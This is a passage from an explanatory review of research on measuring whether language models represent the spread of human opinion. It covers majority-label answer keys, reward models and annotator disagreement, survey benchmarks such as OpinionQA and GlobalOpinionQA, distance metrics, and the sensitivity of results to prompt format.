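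A stricter rule would remove more of the contested questions, where representing people is hardest. The ETHICS researchers set aside about 1,000 contentious scenarios, on which forum users were split roughly evenly, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut ones. Three models scored between 56 and 69 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. The same models were 85 to 90 per cent accurate on the standard test of everyday morality. These models are old, but the gap shows that a model can score well on agreed questions and still be poor at recognizing disagreement. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) includes 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly favourable and 680 in which neither is.

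Tests of cultural knowledge more openly turn a majority's answer into a key. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung et al., 2026) covers more than 30 language-culture combinations, with questions such as when people in a region typically have dinner. Its guidelines for collecting answers said that no answer was objectively correct or incorrect, and each annotator could give up to three. In the multiple-choice version, however, the correct option is the one with the most votes in the region, and reviewers flagged any question with more than one correct option for removal. This key is defensible because the question is about what people typically do. But with as few as five annotators, an answer could come first with only two votes. *CulturalBench* (2024) is stricter, requiring at least four of five annotators to agree.

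The key also depends on whom the researchers ask. In *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (2024), each question has one correct answer for Ghana and another for the United States. The researchers chose these from ratings by annotators in each country. If the two countries' top-rated answers were too similar, they moved down the ratings until they found answers that contrasted, so the "correct" answer was not always the one annotators rated highest.

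National answer keys have the same problem within a country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five Indian regions about everyday customs, and accepted an answer for a region if at least four of the five agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer on 132 questions, but they had the same answer on only 52 (39.4 per cent). For example, when asked when shops most often offer discounts, people in the North, West and Central regions answered Diwali, while those in the East answered Durga Puja. On the other 80 questions, any single key for India would mark at least one region's custom as wrong. The real differences may be smaller, because the panels were small and answers as close as "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different.

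The same study also used multiple choice without an answer key. The researchers asked 79 questions that did not mention any region, offered the regions' different answers as options, and counted which ones the models picked. All eight models chose the Central and North Indian answers 30 to 40 per cent more often than expected. An answer key could not have revealed this, because every option was some region's accepted answer.

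### What a single label leaves out

The same loss occurs when developers prepare data for training. Several annotators often label the same item, and developers usually keep only the majority's label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that this silences minority views, and that an overall accuracy score can hide much worse results for some groups. Suppose the 60/40 split arises because everyone in a larger group prefers A and everyone in a smaller group prefers B. A model that always answers A scores 100 per cent against the majority's label, even though it agrees with nobody in the smaller group.

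*What Majority Labels Hide* cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain it. Majority labels can therefore do more harm than they would if disagreement were mostly carelessness.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues) measured what happens when developers discard disagreement. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies from a language model. Raters disagreed in 85.3 per cent of cases, even if only by one point on a five-point scale. The researchers then trained seven models to be less toxic, using different ways of combining the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, using majority labels reduced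 it by 0.158, and using only the items on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039.

The researchers describe the first result as a 53 per cent improvement over majority voting. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, with a reduction of 0.229, even though it also leaves one label per item. Averaging may have done better than majority voting because a minority's very different ratings can shift an average without changing the majority label. The results show that the discarded ratings contained useful information. But the study measured toxicity rather than representativeness, so it does not show that the resulting models reflect the people who gave those ratings.

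Reward models provide more direct evidence. They predict how much people will like a reply, and developers use their scores to train language models. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared one reward model's predictions with estimates of how many people in ten would prefer each of two replies. The correlation was 0.802 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.572 for prompts with several acceptable answers. The average error was also larger for the second group, at 0.263 compared with 0.163, which matters because a correlation can fall when preferences simply vary less between items. The test used only 150 items and one older model, and the estimates came from three annotators who guessed what other people would prefer.

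A larger study, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), suggests that accuracy can miss this weakness. It examined two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of replies. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39 per cent of pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. Most of the disagreements involved taste or an unclear request. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply was 356 words long and the other 53. Errors in the replies contributed to only 14 per cent of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24 per cent in the second.

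The researchers trained a standard reward model on majority labels, and a second reward model that predicts both the average score and how much people's scores will vary. In the first collection, the two models had almost the same accuracy at predicting which reply annotators preferred, 66.3 and 66.4 per cent. But the second model was better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. It scored 61.5 per cent and the standard model scored 45.8 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

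Even when the researchers trained the standard reward model on every annotator's choice, it scored only 43.8 on the same scale. Its logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, which makes the population's shares the best answer but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge of other models' replies. In the first collection, it named a winner in 73.8 per cent of the pairs people disagreed about and 73.1 per cent of those they agreed on. In the second, it did so somewhat less often when people disagreed (57.3 per cent) than when they agreed (64.6 per cent). Such a judge can penalize a model for a policy that many people would prefer. Among the most divisive prompts in one existing benchmark, the researchers found six where a model had asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge marked that model down in five of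 them. They recommend that tests of general ability use only items on which people largely agree. That would make the verdicts fairer, but it would also remove the items that could show whether a model represents people who disagree.

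## Can a survey's spread of answers replace the answer key?

Survey-based benchmarks use a poll's results in place of an answer key, so their scores measure representativeness in the matching sense.

Most studies follow a procedure from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a poll asks whether Zurich should have (A) more car-free streets, (B) as many as now or (C) fewer. The researcher first calculates the public's answer distribution. Polls reach some groups more easily than others, so polling organizations often give each respondent a weight that makes people from under-sampled groups count for more. Each option's share is the total weight of the people who chose it, divided by the total weight of everyone who answered.

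The researcher then gives the model the question in multiple-choice format. Santurkar and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave each option letter as its next output. They excluded the refusal option and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. Other researchers ask the model to write out percentages or ask it the same question many times, and the choice of method can change the result. Finally, the researcher measures the distance between the two distributions on each question and averages it over all the questions.

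### Choosing a distance

Suppose 50 per cent of people want more car-free streets, 30 per cent want as many as now and 20 per cent want fewer. Model X gives these answers 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the time, and model Y gives them 50, 0 and 50 per cent of the time. Both have a total variation distance of 0.3 from the public's answers, even though model X's surplus "fewer" answers should have been "more", two steps away on the scale, and model Y's should have been "as many as now", only one step away.

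The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. If the options sit at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, it is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. For model X, 0.3 of the probability has to move two steps, from "fewer" to "more", so the distance is 0.6. For model Y, 0.3 has to move one step, so the distance is 0.3.

Santurkar and colleagues turned this distance into an alignment score:

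A = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)],

where W is the Wasserstein distance on a question and N is its number of options. The largest possible distance is N − 1, when everyone is at one end of the scale and the model is at the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1. With three options, model X scores 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.70 and model Y scores 1 − 0.3/2 = 0.85.

Some studies use the Jensen-Shannon distance instead, which ignores the order of the options. It compares each distribution, P and Q, with M, the average of the two:

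JS = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)].

The table applies all three measures to the car-free streets question and adds two simpler models.

| Model's answers (more / same / fewer) | Total variation distance | Alignment score | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 20 / 30 / 50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Y: 50 / 0 / 50 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Random choice: 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
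| "More" every time: 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

The alignment score ranks model Y above model X, but the Jensen-Shannon distance reverses that order because it heavily penalizes model Y for never giving an answer that 30 per cent of people give. Neither ranking is wrong, so the researcher has to decide whether it is worse to leave out the middle position or to reverse the two ends.

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because most poll questions have ordered options. If everyone answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be closer to them than one that always answered "not at all", but the total variation distance would be 1 for both. But the Wasserstein distance assumes that neighbouring options are equally far apart. A resident might think losing car-free streets is a much bigger change than failing to gain any, and the score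 can't reflect that.

The Wasserstein distance is unsuitable for options with no order, such as the four Zurich projects. If A, B and C were three projects, listing them as A, C, B would give models X and Y the same score, 0.85, although nobody's preferences had changed. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) therefore uses total variation for unordered options and Wasserstein for ordered ones. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance and their average.

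In the third row of the table, a model that picks at random scores 0.85, so a score that would look good on an exam may mean very little here. These scores are informative mainly when compared with others, such as those of a random model or another group of people.

### The first survey benchmarks

Santurkar and colleagues used their score to build OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the US public and with 60 groups within it. The models are several generations old, but later studies have reused the questions and the method.

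Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change.

Models trained only to predict text were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, which had further training to follow requests and give preferred answers, leaned towards liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. One of these, text-davinci-003, matched liberals better than very conservative people, scoring 0.721 and 0.661. An older and simpler model, ada, matched both groups better than text-davinci-003 did, scoring 0.798 with liberals and 0.811 with very conservative people.

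This is probably because text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 per cent of its probability to a single option. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time. Approval is the most common view among Democrats, but their views are more varied than that. If a test compared only the most popular answers, this model would have scored as highly representative of Democrats. Ada's higher scores are not necessarily evidence that it had learned more about public opinion, since even random answers can score well.

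All nine models represented some large groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the workers who gave the feedback described in an earlier OpenAI paper were over 65. They add that different workers may have given feedback for OpenAI's commercial models.

They also tried steering the models towards 22 groups on 500 of the most contentious questions. The prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, described it in a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member. Most models moved modestly closer to the group, and none of the differences between groups disappeared. If anything, these results overstate how well steering works, because for each question the researchers kept whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real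 answers, which someone without those answers could not do.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries. Their benchmark, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their values since 1981. They tested one model from Anthropic and measured how similar its answers were to those of people in each country, using 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

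When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would answer, the model's answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes reflected a stereotype. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 per cent of Russians answered "morally unacceptable" and 42.1 per cent "morally acceptable". By default, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent. When asked how a Russian would answer, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9 per cent and "acceptable", the more common answer among Russians, only 0.5 per cent.

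### Results from 2025 and 2026

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied the alignment score to eight models, which they asked to write out percentages for 144 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in 66 countries and territories. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862, and most of the others scored nearly as high. Scores varied more between countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, and its score for China was not especially high.

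Durmus and colleagues found that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring their model's answers closer to those of people who speak those languages. But Liu and colleagues found that using the local language helped in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score over the eight models rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. The later study used newer models and obtained their answers differently, so it is unclear which change explains the different result.

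A national average can also hide topics on which a model does poorly. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, 2026) used Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, with Pew's weights. GPT-4o-mini had an alignment score of about 0.95 on questions that did not mention religion and 0.90 on those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost the same drop. The researchers conclude that these models consistently fail to represent religious views, but their figures are less clear. When they divided the questions more finely, GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on demographic questions (0.888) than on religious ones. A measure related to the Jensen-Shannon distance was almost the same on religious questions as on the others for GPT-4o-mini, and slightly better for Gemini. The evidence of a problem is stronger for some smaller models. In Taiwan, the smallest Llama 3.2 model had a divergence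 of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1, on religious questions in English and 0.81 in Chinese.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also used an opinion survey, this time to test reward models. It had seven models score every option of 493 OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into probabilities. The models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched Southerners with less formal education, whereas OpenAI's tuned models had best matched liberal graduates in 2023. Naming a group in the prompt had almost no effect.

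The overall level of agreement depended much more on the model, ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 on a second dataset. Part of this range may come from converting scores to probabilities. A reward model whose scores are close together produces nearly even probabilities, which can show high agreement even if the scores don't reflect people's opinions. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the study does not cover recent reward models.

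A model's training data may include the poll results it is supposed to reproduce. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, avoided this problem by testing GPT-5.4 before they published the human answers. They wrote 28 short life stories covering work, family, friendships and death, and varied details such as income and age at death. People in the United States read pairs of these stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. After weighting the sample to resemble the adult population, the researchers had 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 then chose between the same pairs.

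GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who read the same pair of lives agreed 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4 and a person was 0.33 when the model answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned first. The researchers estimate that people choose more or less at random about 30 per cent of the time. Allowing for this, they estimate that GPT-5.4 picks the life most people truly prefer in 86 per cent of pairs when it answers at once and 92 per cent when it reasons first, though both figures are imprecise.

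This is good evidence that the model has learned something about what people want from life, but not that it matches the spread of their answers. In an average pair, about 71 per cent of people chose one life and 29 per cent the other. A model that matched this split would agree with people 59 per cent of the time and have an alignment score of 1.00. A model that always picked the more popular life would agree with people more often, 71 per cent of the time, but its alignment score would be only 0.71. GPT-5.4 is more like the second model, since it was far more consistent than people when it saw the same pair twice. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they are not asking whether the model's answers mimic the human distribution.

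The study focused more on how much people value different parts of a life, and these results depended on how the model was asked. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the amounts of income it would trade for a longer life or an easier job were within 50 per cent of the human figures. When it reasoned first, the amounts were off by 50 to 150 per cent, even though it predicted people's choices slightly better. Telling the model about each respondent's age, family and attitudes did not meaningfully improve the results.

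### Should a model match the public?

Suppose 10 per cent of a population believes that the Earth is flat. A model whose answers matched this population's would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Users who ask about geography need correct answers, so a perfect match cannot be the goal for every question.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a coin that lands heads more often than tails to explain the problem. A model that imitates what people write will repeat any tendency they have to write "heads" more often than the coin lands that way, so its answers do not show the coin's true odds. Similarly, how often people express a belief is a different quantity from how likely it is to be true.

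One reply is that opinion benchmarks should leave out factual questions. Liu and colleagues did this, as did Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. To test whether a model can estimate how common a false belief is, a researcher can ask it what share of people believe that the Earth is flat. The model can then correctly answer 10 per cent without endorsing the belief.

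This does not deal with opinions that are harmful without being plainly false. One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether men make better business executives than women. In a country where many people agree, a model has to agree just as often to get a perfect score. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accepts that matching a population's answers is useful for simulating a society, but warns that it may amplify existing biases when a model gives advice.

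The researchers who built the first benchmarks did not present a high score as a goal. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe, warn against treating it as a benchmark to optimize "indiscriminately", and note that closer agreement with some groups could mean repeating racist views. Durmus and colleagues say they wanted to find out which perspectives a model over- or under-represents, and make no definitive claims about the ideal level of representation.

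Some later researchers treat matching a survey's spread of answers as a target. Liu and colleagues take the average distribution across countries as a hypothetical ideal. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains models to match human value distributions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) argues that in policy design and health guidance, the spread of opinion is often more useful than a single answer.

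Much of this disagreement disappears once the purpose is clear. Gong and colleagues want to forecast polls, and a forecast that leaves out unpleasant opinions is a bad one. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) identifies this kind of error in simulated survey respondents. The models it examined included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. For someone predicting how people behave, too little malice in these models is a defect, but the developer of an assistant may have worked hard to produce it.

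The alignment score penalizes a model as much for refusing to share respondents' prejudice as for misjudging how many people want more trees, if its answers are equally far from the survey's on both questions. A developer could reasonably accept a low score on the first question and try to raise it on the second. They would need separate results for each question, because the average combines the two.

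### Whose answers are the standard?

Even when the goal is for a model to match people's answers, its score depends on which people the researcher compares it with. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. It gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the United States, 41.2 per cent of people chose that answer, and in Russia 83.08 per cent did, so the model was about 40 percentage points from the American figure and 82 from the Russian one.

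No other answer would have matched both Americans and Russians. The two countries are almost 42 points apart, so the model's total variation distances from them must add up to at least about 0.42. Its average distance is therefore at least about 0.21, whether it matches one country or falls somewhere between them.

The verdict can also change when a model is compared with other people instead of a perfect score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 for Chile, one of its best results. But the average distribution of answers across all countries was even closer to Chile's than DeepSeek-R1's was, so Liu and colleagues classify Chile as under-represented. The same was true of Slovakia and Mongolia.

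Weights can change which model scores higher within a single country. Suppose the 50/30/20 split on car-free streets came from an online poll of 100 people, of whom 80 were under 40. The younger people split 60/30/10 and the older ones 10/30/60. If only 40 per cent of residents are under 40, each younger respondent should have a weight of 0.5 and each older one a weight of 3. The weighted distribution is 30/30/40. Model X's alignment score rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and model Y's stays at 0.85, so X now scores higher.

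Shankar and colleagues used the survey's weights, while Durmus and colleagues and Liu and colleagues counted every respondent in a country equally. Weighting is usually better when the standard is a whole population, but it can correct only for characteristics that the survey recorded.

The result also depends on the survey's date. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with three rounds of the World Values Survey and found that both were closest to the most recent, from 2017 to 2022. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) warns that a model adjusted to match a survey may stop matching the population as opinions change, so researchers may have to repeat the comparison with each new survey. Wu and Bodhwani point out that even a current survey is only an estimate. With a random sample of 1,000 people, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error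 of about three percentage points, so a smaller gap between a model and the survey may be due to chance.

Building models in the countries that will use them may not solve the problem. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested small models from the United States, Poland and China on people from all three countries, and no model was closest to the people of its own country. The Chinese model's worst result was for China. They then trained the Polish model further on the five groups it had matched worst. Results improved for all five, and the average distance fell by 16.8 per cent, but the worst-matched groups shifted from older Americans to older Chinese people.

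## Do a model's multiple-choice answers show what it would say?

Researchers obtain a model's answer distribution in three main ways, and each measures something different.

Most of the early studies read the model's answers from its token probabilities. A model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the researcher can record the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. These probabilities show which option the model would pick if it had to reply immediately with a letter.

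The researcher can instead sample many replies. How much they vary depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of 1, the shares of one-letter replies approach the token probabilities as the number of runs grows. At zero, the model gives its most probable answer every time. Sampling also works when a model reasons before it answers, so that its first token doesn't reveal its choice.

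A verbalized distribution is a list of percentages that the model writes when asked how a group would answer. The percentages are a forecast of other people's answers, so the model's own choices may not match them.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, illustrate the formats with the question "How important is family in your life?" In their example, the token probabilities for "very", "rather", "not very" and "not at all important" are 21, 65, 10 and 4 per cent, while the verbalized forecast is 40, 35, 15 and 10 per cent. The total variation distance between the two is 0.30. The model would answer "rather important", but its forecast gives "very important" the highest percentage.

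### Which method comes closest to people's answers?

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the odds in the prompt. The model matched them much better when it wrote out the percentages or a sequence of 30 flips.

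They then tested five models on real opinions. They took 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and added a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models answered for a group, such as Democrats or the people of a country. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers for the three models they tested with all three methods. For the sequences, each model wrote 30 answers in a single reply.

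| Model | Verbalized percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even spread over the options had a distance of 0.363, so the token probabilities did worse than a method that uses no information about the group. The choice of method also reversed the models' ranking. GPT-4 was the best of the three by its percentages and the worst by its token probabilities.

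The token probabilities did badly partly because they put nearly all the weight on one or two options. When the researchers flattened GPT-4's probabilities without changing their order, its distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273, but the same adjustment hardly helped Llama 3. The sequences had a different disadvantage, because even 30 answers drawn from the group's true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, just by chance.

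These models are now old, and their best results were modest even then. On the US opinion and book questions, GPT-4's percentages were an average distance of 0.204 from the real ones, compared with 0.250 for people who guessed how others would answer. Meister and colleagues are not reassured by this, because people are known to be poor at guessing the opinions of the opposing party. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. When told to answer as Democrats, they answered that they were "very likely" to read a book 25 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real Democrats. Showing the models how the same group had answered five similar questions made this error much smaller.

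### A good forecast can hide a different answer

Liu and colleagues asked what we can infer about a model's answers from a good verbalized score. They had three models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B, answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and territories. On average, the option with the highest verbalized percentage differed from the one with the highest token probability on 37 per cent of the questions.

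The verbalized percentages had better alignment scores (0.843 to 0.875) than the token probabilities (0.765 to 0.804). The researchers then compared only the most likely answer in each distribution with the most common human answer, giving partial credit for neighbouring options. On this measure, the verbalized percentages scored 0.765 to 0.809 and the token probabilities 0.748 to 0.813. The verbalized percentages did slightly better for two models and slightly worse for Llama.

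The models' verbalized percentages were hardly better than their token probabilities at identifying the most common human answer. Their advantage came from matching the spread of human answers more closely. The researchers measured spread by normalized entropy, which is 0 when all answers fall on one option and 1 when the options have equal shares. Human answers averaged 0.77. When the prompt named no country, the verbalized percentages averaged 0.83 to 0.87, which is a little too even, while the token probabilities averaged only 0.17 to 0.51.

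Which method to use depends on the purpose. Someone forecasting a poll should use the percentages, since the forecast also has to get the spread of answers right. Someone who wants to know which option a model will pick should use its token probabilities or sample its replies. A developer who reports only the verbalized score may credit a model with a range of views that its users never see.

### How Mongolia came second

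Liu and colleagues asked OLMo the survey questions without naming a country and compared its verbalized percentages with the answers from all 66 places. Oddly, Mongolia was the second-closest match, ahead of every English-speaking country except the United States, although OLMo had seen almost no Mongolian text in training.

Mongolians' answers to this survey are spread almost evenly over the options, and so are OLMo's percentages. The table compares OLMo's alignment scores with those of a perfectly even spread.

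| Country | OLMo's percentages | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 |

OLMo's scores for the United States and Mongolia are nearly the same, but it beats the even spread by 0.092 for the United States and only 0.025 for Mongolia. A model that knows nothing about Mongolia could get most of the Mongolian score. The researchers do not rule out that OLMo's opinions are close to those of Mongolians, but the alignment score is weak evidence that they are.

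*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a similar problem with scores on six cultural dimensions. The models' scores for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, so a country whose real scores were near the middle would look well represented whatever the models had learned about it. The study concluded that closeness to a country's real scores was not a sufficient measure.

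The pattern already appeared in some of the first survey benchmarks. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers were about equally spread on both questions. A language model has no sensible answer to a census question about its own life, but the researchers also analyzed the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Again, the groups that the models appeared to represent best were generally those whose answers were most evenly spread across the options.

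This may also explain which groups text-predicting models matched best in the study by Santurkar and colleagues. The best-matched groups were people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics, whose answers were more evenly spread than those of other income, political and religious groups. The models poorly matched people aged 65 and over and widowed people, whose answers were the least evenly spread among age groups and marital statuses. The scores may therefore reflect how divided each group is more than whose opinions the models had learned.

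### Combining the two distributions

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the model's own favourite answer and most of the spread of its forecast. They mix the two distributions,

D = wT + (1 − w)V,

where T is the token-probability distribution, V is the verbalized distribution and w is a weight between 0 and 1. In the example about family, a weight of 0.2 gives 36, 41, 14 and 9 per cent. "Rather important" now comes first, as it does in the token probabilities, but the mixture is only 0.06 away from the verbalized percentages.

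The weight for each model and dataset minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the distance between D and V. The second is a penalty that applies when any option has a larger share of D than the model's own favourite, and grows with the gap. A multiplier on the penalty controls how much the favourite matters relative to the spread.

The researchers tested the mixture on six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the three datasets that Meister and colleagues had used. The verbalized percentages were highest for the same answer as the token probabilities on 71.6 per cent of questions, and the mixture was on 95.6 per cent. But the total variation distance from people's answers also rose, from 28.8 to 33.8 per cent.

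Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the distribution is for. Liu and colleagues weight the two measures equally, so a 24-point gain in consistency easily outweighs a five-point increase in distance. But a poll forecaster has no reason to give up any accuracy to match the model's favourite answer. Consistency is also easy for the mixture to achieve, because it includes the token probabilities that define the favourite. Neither the model's replies nor its forecasts follow the mixed distribution.

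The mixture made the country ranking more plausible. Mongolia fell from second place to tenth for OLMo, and by an average of 11.3 places across the six models. To check the new ranking, the researchers used two kinds of test to measure what each model knew about everyday life in 11 of the countries, then compared its accuracy for each country with its alignment score there. The correlation was higher with the mixture than with the verbalized percentages in ten of 12 comparisons. That supports the correction, although 11 countries are few and some of the differences were small.

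### The order and labels of the options

All of these methods assume that the model's answers depend on the content of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. If a model's answers depended only on content, it would choose A half the time across both orders of a two-option question. Every model they tested departed substantially from half, and the smaller ones often chose A almost regardless of which answer it labeled. With GPT-2, swapping the order of "male" and "female" could change which sex appeared over-represented.

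Survey researchers usually deal with order effects by averaging over different orders. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this, models trained only to predict text spread their answers almost evenly on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to the US population's. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even spread on only six of the 25 questions.

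Averaging a model's answers over all possible orders of the options removes position bias, but it can't recover a preference that the model never expressed. Suppose a model always picks whichever of the four Zurich projects is listed first. Averaged over all orders, it will choose each project 25 per cent of the time, which looks like the answers of an evenly divided city.

Later tests suggest that order matters less for larger models. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) offered models choices with different features and prices. Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option and Llama 3.3 70B favoured it less strongly, while GPT-4o had little or no order bias.

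On opinion questions, however, GPT-4o and other large models were sensitive to format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. Both changes significantly altered every model's answers. The average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between the countries in the survey (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

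Khan and colleagues also had the models compare job applicants' cover letters written to convey different cultural values. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. None of the models in these studies is among the strongest of late 2026, so the size of such effects in today's leading models is uncertain.

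### Forced answers and free answers

A model may also prefer not to choose any of the options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied this with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but they can't be neutral. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

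Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the statements and options without telling them they had to pick one. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never gave a valid answer. A version of Mistral 7B gave valid answers most often, 75.8 per cent of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies and found that 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and only six were refusals. Many of the invalid replies would have been reasonable answers to a user.

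They then pressed the models to choose, sometimes by adding that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten versions of the prompt, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14.

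Finally, Röttger and colleagues removed the options and asked for a blog post, an opinion piece or some other text that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement changed in the other direction, so the format seems to have shifted the answers one way rather than just adding noise. Even in free text, both models contradicted themselves on some statements when the writing task changed. Because the prompts required a clear stance, these replies were also not what a model would write without that requirement.

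The models are several generations old, so the exact figures should not be applied to current ones. The researchers' advice is less dated. They recommend testing a model in the setting where people will use it, varying the prompt, and limiting any claim about its opinions to that setting.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similarly limited case for continuing to use the test. It accepts that fixed options can't capture everything a model might write about politics, but argues that they allow consistent comparisons among many models. It therefore presents its results only as positions on this test. This is a reasonable use of forced answers, as long as nobody treats those positions as a summary of what the model writes to its users.

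### Faults that surveys share with exams

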